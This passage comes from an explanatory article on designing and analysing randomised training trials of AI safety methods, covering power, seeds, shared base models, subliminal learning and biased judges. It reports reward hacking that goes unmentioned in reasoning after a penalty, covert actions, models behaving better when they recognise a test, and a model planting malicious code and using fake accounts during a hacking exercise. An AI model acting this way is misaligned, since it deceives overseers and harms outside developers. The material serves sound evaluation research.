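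That describes the check accurately. In the formula's terms, they estimated part of W and learned nothing about B. This matters less when the claimed difference is large. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the more helpful answer on 89.7% of prompts and the less helpful one on 9.1%, and an unlucky seed probably would not reverse that. Manoranjan and colleagues also report that this model won 89.7% of prompts after learning from its own rewritten answers and 83.4% after learning from a larger model's, but B could easily account for a 6-point difference between two single runs. They report that the whole procedure took about 20 GPU-hours for their largest model, which has 70 billion weights, so a few extra seeds for the 8-billion-weight model might have been feasible even if repeating all seven was not.

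### Calculating the number of runs

A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, applied the standard power calculation to reinforcement learning, and it works the same way for randomised training experiments.

With n runs in each arm and a standard deviation of SD between runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of SD × √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed difference to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, because a normally distributed quantity falls less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, or above it, 80% of the time. Setting the effect equal to 1.96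 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect².

The standard deviation (SD) here should be that of the scores the trial will analyse, so it already includes the sampling noise from a finite number of prompts. When Feng and colleagues measured their 20 models again, the SD was 0.189 for admitting failure and 0.048 for solving puzzles. A training penalty that kept models close to their starting behaviour reduced the SD for admitting failure to 0.089. The table gives the number of runs each arm needs to detect a change of 10 percentage points.

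| Outcome | SD between runs | Runs per arm | Runs per arm, corrected for small samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting failure | 0.189 | 57 | 57 |
| Admitting failure, with the penalty | 0.089 | 13 | 14 |
| Solving puzzles | 0.048 | 4 | 5 |

The last column is needed because the formula treats the SD as known. A real trial estimates the SD from its own runs, so with few runs the t-test requires a larger difference. A simple correction adds 1.96²/4, or about one run per arm, before rounding up. This makes little difference at 57 runs, but for the puzzle score, five runs per arm give a power of about 82%, compared with only about 69% for four. With four per arm, the randomisation test is even stricter, reaching the 5% level only if every treated model beats every control.

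The number of runs needed grows with the square of SD/effect, so detecting a change of 5 points in admissions instead of 10 would take 225 runs per arm. If the method changes the spread, the sum of the two arms' variances replaces 2 × SD². With SDs of 0.189 in one arm and 0.089 in the other, detecting a 10-point change takes about 35 runs per arm before the correction. Pairing runs also reduces the number needed, but only to the extent that the two outcomes in a pair are correlated.

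The SD is usually the least certain part of the calculation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds, but even that leaves a wide range. If a pilot of ten gives an SD of 0.189, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.13 to 0.35, and the trial could need anywhere from 27 to 190 runs per arm. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated an SD of 4.4 points from three runs, which gives an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm for 90% power to detect a 6.3-point effect, but using the ends of that interval instead gives 3 and about 400.

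A figure taken from another study's training recipe is no more reliable. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech-recognition models, found that the number of seeds required differed by more than a factor of two between two amounts of training data. It describes estimates based on six runs as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

The formula also assumes that outcomes roughly follow a bell curve. Two of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, which looks more like a recipe that usually works and occasionally fails. If it fails one time in three, an arm with three runs has about a 30% chance of containing no failures. The developer would then underestimate the spread and, more importantly, would not learn that the recipe sometimes fails.

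Few teams can afford 57 large training runs per arm. A smaller trial can still be better than nothing if people read the estimate together with its margin of error. But suppose a team runs four per arm on a behaviour with an SD of 0.189, and the method truly reduces misbehaviour by 10 points. The trial's power is roughly 12% or less. The observed difference must exceed 26 points to be significant, so every significant result will either be at least 2.6 times the true effect or have the wrong sign. If teams publish only the significant results, readers will greatly overestimate how well the method works.

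### Reporting the best of many variants

Picking the best of several variants exaggerates effects in the same way. Suppose a team invents ten versions of a safety method, all useless, and trains one model with each. The outcomes differ only by chance. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, so with a standard deviation of 0.189, the best version will appear to improve behaviour by about 29 points on average. Four runs of each version reduce this inflation to about 15 points, and even 57 runs of each leave nearly 4 points.

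Significance tests don't solve this by themselves. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The tests here would share a control arm, which changes the figure somewhat but leaves it far above 5%.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that the best of many BERT runs with different random seeds scored substantially higher than the average run, and on some datasets was competitive with newer models that had better pretraining. A reader who saw only the best score could have credited the training method with a gain that came from the seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* also warns against reporting only the top few of several trials.

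To avoid this inflation, the team should estimate the effect only from new runs. It trains a new set of models with fresh seeds, randomly assigning each run to the winning version or the control. If the winning version is useless, the expected difference between the new groups is zero, because the luck that made it win came from the old seeds. A version may also have won partly because it suited the prompts used in the search, so the team should hold some prompts back for the test. It should choose the outcome measure and the number of runs before it starts, and it shouldn't add the old runs to increase the sample, because that would bring some of the inflation back.

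A team could instead test all ten versions at full size, using a stricter significance threshold of 5% divided by the number of tests. With an SD of 0.189 and a target effect of 10 points, each arm would then need 96 runs, or 1,056 in total including the control arm. A search with four runs per version, followed by a confirmation with 57 runs per arm, takes 154 runs in total.

The plan with fewer runs often picks the wrong version because its search is so small. If one of the ten versions improves behaviour by 10 points and the other nine do nothing, the good one ranks first only a little more than a third of the time. The confirmatory trial will usually show that a useless winner has no effect, but it can't recover a good version that the search discarded. A team with few runs may do better to start with two or three versions that it has strong reasons to think will work.

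## What a shared pretrained model does to the experiment

The calculations so far counted fine-tuning runs, which in most trials all start from the same base model. This doesn't bias the comparison between the arms. If the base model is unusually prone to lying, treated and control runs inherit the tendency equally, and it cancels when we subtract one average from the other. But the method's effect may depend on the base model, so a trial's answer that is valid for that base may be wrong for others.

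A drug trial in a single hospital has the same limitation. Random assignment makes the estimate unbiased for that hospital's patients, even if they are unusual. But if its nurses catch a dangerous side effect earlier than nurses elsewhere, the drug will look safer than it would in other hospitals, and recruiting more patients there won't reveal this. Fine-tuning runs from one base model are even more alike than one hospital's patients, because they start with identical weights. Chang and colleagues call two models that differ only in the seed of their later training "MZ twins", after monozygotic (identical) twins.

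### When only one base model matters

For some decisions, a developer only needs to test a method on its own base model. If a company is about to fine-tune its next release from a finished checkpoint, it needs to know whether the method works on that checkpoint. The uncertainty then comes from differences between runs, so using half the runs on other base models would make the answer less precise. One base model is also enough to refute a claim that a method always works.

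The reply fails once the company pretrains a new base model and keeps using the method without testing it again. The new base usually differs in size, data and architecture. Even an exact repeat of the old pretraining would give a different model. Chang and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-weight model two more times with its original seed, data and initial weights, then gave all three models the same safety training. The jailbreaks that worked on the repeats matched those that worked on the original only slightly better than if the seeds had been different.

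Small changes to pretraining can also alter the effect of later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 checkpoint with 1 billion weights. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the checkpoint's training so far. All six copies went through identical fine-tuning and DPO. After fine-tuning, they scored within about a point of one another on refusals, instruction-following and general ability, so testing them at that stage would not have revealed how differently DPO would affect them. DPO lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 32.2 points in the copy whose additional pretraining used web text, but by only 24.0 points in the copy whose additional pretraining used safety-related text.

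Each of those figures averages three seeds, but the seeds cover only the stages after pretraining, so there is still just one copy per kind of text. Lu and colleagues reproduced the result in a second model family, which makes it more convincing. However, the difference almost disappeared when the extra text made up only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training.

### The same treatment on different starting models

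Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts, often by fine-tuning it on answers selected from its own output. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether this reduces or reinforces bad behaviour. They first fine-tuned models to misbehave in particular ways. To produce sycophancy, they trained models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the models then also confirmed wrong answers. They then applied five kinds of consistency training, with five seeds each.

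In Llama 3.1 8B, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points when the experiment started from the base model, but sycophancy fell by 0.2 points when it started from the instruction-tuned version. Each figure averages 25 runs, so more runs on either model alone would not have shown this difference. The average rise across the study's five smaller models was 4.2 points, so the other three must have averaged close to zero, and nearly all of the average effect came from the Llama base model.

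Africa and Mani credit RLHF with protecting the instruction-tuned model, but the two starting points differ in all of Meta's post-training.

The starting point mattered less for reward hacking, which fell by 16.0 points when training started from the base model and by 14.9 when it started from the instruction-tuned one. But in the 70-billion-parameter versions of the same two models, reward hacking did not fall in any of the ten runs and rose by 23.0 points on average. Each combination of model and method had only one seed, so the size of the rise is uncertain. But a developer who tested the method on the small models would probably have wrongly expected it to reduce reward hacking in the large ones.

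An even odder case comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training, reports that when researchers replaced the usual rewards with random ones, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen had already seen many of the test problems in pretraining, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

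*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two checkpoints of OLMo 2 ended up with different results after training on the same answers with the same random rewards. The difference between them therefore can't be explained by each model learning from its own answers. So a trial on Qwen alone, however many seeds it used, could correctly find that random rewards help Qwen but be useless as a guide to other models.

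### Spreading the runs over several bases

A trial can include several base models and compare the arms within each. Suppose the method's effect on base model j is

τ + bⱼ,

where τ is the average effect over some population of base models and bⱼ is how far base j departs from that average. Let V_b be the variance of bⱼ. Let V_e be the variance between runs that share a base and a recipe. The team uses J bases and trains K runs per arm on each.

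On one base, the average of the K treated runs has variance V_e/K, and so does the average of the K control runs. The difference between them therefore varies around τ + bⱼ with variance 2V_e/K. As an estimate of τ, it is also off by bⱼ, so its total variance is V_b + 2V_e/K. Averaging the differences from J independent bases divides this by J:

Var = V_b/J + 2V_e/(JK).

The formula has no term for variation between bases in their untreated behaviour, because each base contributes to both arms. Using some bases for the treated runs and others for the controls would add that variation back.

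Suppose both standard deviations are 0.10, so V_b and V_e are each 0.01, and the team can afford 20 fine-tuning runs.

| Base models | Runs per arm on each base | V_b/J | 2V_e/(JK) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.055 |

The second term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of runs. The first term shrinks only when the team adds bases, so with one base the standard error can't fall below 0.10, however many runs the team adds.

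A team with one base wouldn't see this in its own data. It would calculate a standard error of 0.045 from its 20 runs, which is correct for that base but less than half the standard error for the population of bases. Estimating V_b takes at least two bases, and estimating it reliably takes many more. With five bases, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96, because it is based on only five differences. The margin is then about 18 points. With ten bases it is about 12, so even a ten-base trial could easily miss a 10-point effect.

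A developer preparing a new base model wants to predict the effect on that particular base, which is harder than estimating the average effect. The effect on the new base will differ from the average, so the variance of the prediction error is V_b plus the variance above. The standard error is 0.148 after testing one base, 0.118 after five and 0.114 after ten. These figures apply only if the new base comes from the same population as the old ones, which is doubtful if it is ten times larger. Testing several old bases helps a little, but the developer would learn more about the new base from a small trial on it.

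The table also leaves out the cost of pretraining. If a base costs C_p to pretrain and a fine-tuning run costs C_f, a trial costs J(C_p + 2K × C_f). Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

K = √[(V_e/V_b) × (C_p/C_f)].

If the variances are equal and pretraining costs 100 times as much as a fine-tuning run, the team should train ten runs per arm on each base. If suitable bases are already public, C_p is zero, and the team should train one run per arm on as many bases as possible. These allocations don't apply to a method used during pretraining, because every treated run needs its own base.

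Published base models are rarely a random sample, so a result generalises only to bases that resemble the ones tested. Results from five seeds of one pretraining recipe apply to that recipe. Five models from five companies differ in many more ways and will probably have a larger V_b.

### The MultiBERTs experiment

The MultiBERTs experiment from 2021 is the best early example of this design. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 versions of BERT, a model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text, which let them test a treatment on 25 separate bases. To weaken the association between gender and occupation, they trained each version in the same way for another 50,000 steps on sentences in which a program had randomly swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she".

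They measured the association by training a small additional network to work out whom a pronoun refers to, leaving the BERT model itself unchanged. They tested this network on template sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation between the network's gender bias for each occupation and the share of women in that occupation according to US labour statistics. They trained five of these networks for each BERT model to reduce the effect of chance differences between them.

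The scores of the 25 untreated models ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The additional networks caused some of this variation, but not most of it. After averaging the five scores for each model, the standard deviation between models was 0.11, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed had made no difference.

The treated models scored between 0.0 and 0.4, which overlaps with the untreated range. Someone comparing a treated model with an untreated model from another seed could have concluded that the treatment increased bias. Comparing each treated model with its own untreated version avoids this. The average score fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a paired effect of −0.162 with a p-value of 0.001. Accuracy barely changed, from 62.6% to 62.3%.

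In the notation above, J is 25 and each base has one model per arm. No random draw was necessary, because every base appears in both arms. The untreated models got no extra training, so the −0.162 combines the effect of the swapped words with the effect of 50,000 more steps. A stronger control would have trained for the same number of steps on unswapped text. The extra steps alone seem unlikely to have caused the whole fall, since the models had already trained for 2 million steps, but the experiment can't rule out that they caused part of it.

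Sellam and colleagues calculated the p-value with a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. Theirs draws both models and test items:

1. Arrange each arm's results in a grid, with one column for each pretraining seed and one row for each of the 60 occupations.
2. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, putting each back after drawing it. Some seeds appear two or three times and others not at all.
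3. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the same way.
4. Calculate the bias score of every drawn model on the drawn occupations, average the scores in each arm, and subtract one average from the other. Both arms use the same drawn seeds and occupations, which preserves the pairing.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to get 1,000 differences. Their spread estimates the uncertainty, and the share of them on the wrong side of zero is the p-value.

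In their second comparison, the researchers pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text and tested whether this reduced bias more than adding 50,000 steps at the end. The new models didn't share bases with the old ones, so the researchers had to draw the seeds separately for each arm. The average bias was 0.192 for the new models and 0.256 for the models given the extra steps.

| What the bootstrap redraws | p-value |
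|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

Redrawing only the seeds treats these 60 occupations as the only ones that matter, which makes the difference look convincing. The evidence is weak once the calculation allows for other occupations giving different results. Most of the earlier examples had the opposite fault of redrawing the prompts but keeping the models fixed. The new models were also trained with 20 hidden words per text, whereas the original 25 had up to 80, so part of any difference could come from that setting, and no bootstrap can correct for this.

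The Multi-Bootstrap's mathematical guarantee applies as the numbers of seeds and test items both grow large. With two bases, half of all draws would pick the same base twice. If a team fine-tunes one base 25 times, every draw contains only that base, so the interval still doesn't measure how results would vary with other bases.

### Larger models since 2021

Each BERT model took about 4.5 days to pretrain on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Larger models need far more computation. Chang and colleagues cite ten pretraining runs for models with 7 billion weights, each taking about 15,000 GPU-hours. Later studies have therefore mostly used existing collections of models or only a few base models.

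Among later studies, Chang and colleagues' is the closest in scale. They took 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection with 25 pretraining datasets and three seeds for each. They gave every base model the same safety training, once with each of two seeds, and measured how often jailbreaks worked on the resulting 150 models, which had 1 billion weights each.

In the study, the pretraining dataset accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance between models, the particular pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%. The intervals are wide, from 16% to 59% for the pretraining run. These are shares of the variance in the level of a behaviour. Every model had the safety training, so the study can't show how much the effect of that training differs between base models, which is what V_b measures. A base model could be easy to jailbreak both before and after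 a treatment, even if the treatment helps it as much as it helps other base models.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) finetuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

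The two bases could respond in opposite directions. In the versions their developers released, instruction tuning moved one measure of belief bias from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two datasets, most of the resulting models kept the direction associated with their base. This is good evidence that the starting model matters, but it can't show which of its properties matter, because OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, and J is only 2.

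### When one run changes another

Interference, where one run's treatment changes another's outcome, is a separate problem from sharing a pretrained model. Separate runs usually interfere through something a team shares to save money. Interference can also occur between examples within a single run.

The runs may also share a reward model. If the team finishes training it before the trial and then freezes it, it causes no interference between runs. All the runs still inherit its quirks, as they do the base model's, so the result is specific to that reward model. But many teams keep updating the reward model with ratings of recent answers. Suppose an honesty method would lower a model's rate of lying from 40% to 30%. The treated models' answers go into the pool that people rate, the raters like their frankness, and the updated reward model starts to favour frankness in every run. The control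 runs now lie 34% of the time instead of 40%. The measured effect is therefore 4 points instead of 10, and adding runs won't correct the error.

The same thing happens more directly if a team trains one arm on answers that the other arm wrote. This can happen by accident, for example when a company stores the output of all its experimental models and later samples from it to build a dataset. The effect depends on which model wrote the data. Africa and Mani replaced half of the answers in one of their consistency-training experiments with answers from another model of the same size, and the reduction in reward hacking doubled. When the replacements came from a model with 70 billion weights, the reduction almost vanished. These figures are noisy, since two versions of the experiment with no replacements differed by 5 points when they should have matched, but the changes were much larger than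 that.

A discovery from 2025 shows why filtering the data before reusing it may not solve the problem. In a trial about honesty, for example, removing every answer that touches on honesty may not be enough.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) outlines subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered and named. The experimenters instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers, which contain no reference to cats. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on these sequences, and the student sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B.

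Their explanation is that the instruction or training that gives the teacher its trait also slightly changes the probabilities of everything it writes, including numbers. If the student starts from the same weights, learning to imitate those numbers tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, so it picks up the trait too. In their experiments, transfer through numbers largely required the two models to share a base model.

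Later studies agree that a shared base makes the transfer much stronger, but disagree about whether it is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

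Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small models and separately varied what the teacher and student had in common. Each student had matched controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the animal preference. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control, and the median gain in probability among those students.

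| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains exclude students that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect in the lower rows is even smaller. Still, every row had far more successes than chance would produce. A shared starting point therefore helps a lot but is not strictly required. Tang and colleagues had to retrain two of the models because they found that published versions labelled as having different initial weights did not have them. Anyone who counts published models as separate bases should check for the same mistake.

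The advantage of a shared base is less clear when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Developers often use this method to train small models from larger ones. Tang and colleagues found that it passed a preference between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tried.

Skills can pass from teacher to student this way, as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student with the same base model improved at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though it remained far behind the teacher. A matched control, trained on the untaught base model's answers to the same prompts, stayed at 26.6%. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, and its own control scored 9.3%.

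The arms of a randomised training experiment normally start from the same base model. This makes the runs comparable, but traits also pass most easily between models that share a base. If a control run trains on mathematics solutions from a treated run, it may pick up some of the treatment's effect, and filtering out honesty-related text won't remove it. It is uncertain how often this transfer, known as subliminal learning, would happen with safety methods. Most of the evidence is about models passing on a preference for a particular animal, and Africa and Mani dropped subliminal learning from their study because they couldn't produce it reliably across models and datasets.

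The precautions need few resources compared with the training. The team can generate any shared data before randomisation, using a model that belongs to neither arm, and freeze the reward model or give each run its own copy. It should also record which model wrote each dataset. The same model should write the training answers for both arms. If a model with the same base as the runs wrote the honest answers for the treated arm and people wrote the neutral answers for the control arm, the treated runs may become more like that model for reasons unrelated to honesty.

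If some runs have to exchange data, counting each connected group as one unit makes the comparison valid again but much less precise. Twenty runs in four groups then count as only four units, and with two groups in each arm, the randomisation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.33.

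## Measuring behaviour without favouring one arm

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start of training, but researchers must still measure how often the trained models misbehave. Usually a judge, either a person or another language model, reads each answer and decides whether it counts as misbehaviour. A safety method can change how often the judge is right. Random assignment can't prevent this difference in accuracy between the arms, because the treatment causes it.

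Suppose the models in both arms lie in 30% of their answers, so the method hasn't changed how often they lie. The control models lie clumsily, so the judge misses only 10% of their lies and reports a rate of 27%. The treated models have learned to lie more subtly, so the judge misses 40% and reports 18%. The apparent 9-point improvement comes entirely from the difference in how many lies the judge missed.

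### Judges that miss more in one arm

Let p be the true rate of misbehaviour, m the share of misbehaviour that the judge misses, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − m − f).

If m and f are the same in both arms, subtracting one arm from the other gives

measured effect = true effect × (1 − m − f).

A judge that misses 20% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers in both arms shrinks every measured effect by a quarter, but it can't make a useless method look successful. The judge creates a false effect only when its miss rate (m) or false-positive rate (f) differs between the arms.

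Human judges can have this problem too. In the RLHF study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from the model after training. The training therefore raised m, and anyone who measured correctness by the evaluators' approval would have mistaken this rise for better answers.

Changing judges partway through a trial can also create a false effect. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, and two language-model judges labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once across the 20 answers for 32% of the prompts with one judge and 27.3% with the other. If a team grades its control runs with one judge and its treated runs with another, a gap like this will look like an effect of the method.

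The two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels. But most answers were refusals, so judges assigning labels at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree on about 71%, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.62. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since both judges may miss the same subtle lie.

Checking the judge against human labels is better, but the check has to cover each arm separately. In the example with the subtle lies, the judge is right about 97% of the control answers and 88% of the treated ones. A team that reported only the pooled accuracy of 92.5% would probably satisfy most readers, but they wouldn't see the nine-point difference between the arms.

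Checking the answers the judge passed is most useful, because they include the lies it missed. About 4% of the passed answers are lies in the control arm, compared with 15% in the treated arm. If people label 200 passed answers from each arm, they should find roughly 8 lies in the control arm and 29 in the treated arm. Adding the estimated missed lies to those the judge caught brings the rate of lying in both arms to about 30%, and labelling so few answers adds a standard error of only about 2 points to the difference. The sample should include answers from every run, and the people labelling them need more time or information than the judge had, such as an answer key, or they may miss the same lies.

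Blinding means hiding from the judge which arm an answer came from. For a language-model judge, the team removes run labels, mixes the two arms' answers in random order, and uses the same judge and instructions throughout. Blinding matters even more with human judges, since someone who has spent months on a method may read a borderline answer from the treated arm generously. Blinding can fail if the treated models have picked up a telltale phrase from their training data. The team can check for this by asking judges to guess the arm, although they may also guess correctly because the method works and the treated answers are visibly better.

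Blinding would not have fixed the problem in the example, because the judge missed more lies in the treated arm without being told which arm it was scoring. Blinding also doesn't help if the same judge scored the models' answers during reinforcement learning. That training rewarded the models for giving answers that this judge scores highly, so the team needs a different judge for the test.

### A penalty on written reasoning

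Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of misbehaviour, although plans to cheat often appear there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

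Searching the reasoning for those words would have made it look as if the penalty cut shortcuts by more than half. Counting only the hacks that the model openly discussed would also have shown a fall when hacking had risen. If the number of hacks rose in line with the features of the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number openly discussed fell from 89 to 80, while the number not openly discussed rose from 11 to 46.

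Google's rough equivalent of a control arm was a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty. The model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in talk, although with one run per arm the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the penalty affected the hacking itself is weaker, because the 26% rise is a before-and-after change and models often learn to hack more during reinforcement learning even without such a penalty.

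A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalise it for mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting behaviour. The models learned to cheat on their tasks while writing reasoning that appeared to solve them honestly. A trial of a method against cheating should therefore examine the submitted work, for instance by running the code on hidden tests, and use the reasoning only as supporting evidence.

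### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect judge of actions can give misleading results if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training scenarios, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model.

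The models' reasoning often included the idea that the scenario might be a test. To find out whether this affected behaviour, Schoen and colleagues edited the reasoning so that it did or did not treat the scenario as a test, then let the models continue. Covert actions became rarer when it did and more common when it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that recognising the test caused part of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%.

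The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, faced a similar problem in October 2026. In July, it had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. The model tried to slip malicious code into the software of a developer unconnected to the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

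In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such behaviour is. Another model generated fake results for every command, so nothing reached the real internet.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so | Stated that the results of its commands were fabricated |
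|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
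| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or recognising the test explains the improvement. The replay can't show which explanation is right, because the released models differ in much more than one safety method.

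A model may also hold back if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, which makes it look safer than it is. If it thinks only that its target is simulated, it may attack more freely than it would attack a real person. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for this reason, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

### When the method itself changes recognition

The two arms of a randomised trial differ only in whether the method is applied, but the method may affect how often models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a team tests its models on 100 scenarios, half with a blatant temptation to misbehave and half with a mild one. Models misbehave in 60% of the blatant scenarios they think are real and 20% of the mild ones, but never in scenarios they recognise as tests. The control models recognise none of the scenarios as tests. The method teaches the treated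 models to recognise 80% of the blatant ones and has no other effect.

| Scenarios compared | Misbehaviour, control arm | Misbehaviour, treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 of 100 (40%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |
| All unrecognised | 40 of 100 (40%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Blatant, unrecognised | 30 of 50 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Mild, unrecognised | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The method caused the 24-point fall in the first row, but that result from this test is a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use, where models seldom think they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happens in the company's internal use. In this example, the method would make no difference if the models believed every scenario was real.

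Dropping the scenarios that a model recognised does not solve the problem, as the second row still shows a fall of 13 points. Only 10 of the 60 remaining treated scenarios are blatant, compared with half of the control ones, so the treated models now face an easier set. The random draw made the full arms comparable, but dropping scenarios because of something the treatment changed undoes this.

Comparing blatant scenarios with blatant ones and mild with mild gives the right answer here, but only because we know what made a test easy to recognise. In practice, a model may sometimes reason more carefully, which may make it both more likely to notice the test and less likely to misbehave. Nobody records how carefully it reasoned, so we can't group the results by that.

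Dropping whole models causes the same bias. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay of the original incident because it recognised the simulation too often. That is reasonable when describing individual models, but in a randomised trial the same rule would remove more runs from whichever arm's training had made models recognise the simulation more often.

How often a model mentions being tested is also an unreliable measure of how often it recognises a test. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in 2% of its attempts, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have suggested the idea in some of those cases. Training can also change how much a model's reasoning reveals, as Google's accident shows, so a method could make models mention tests less often without making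 them recognise fewer.

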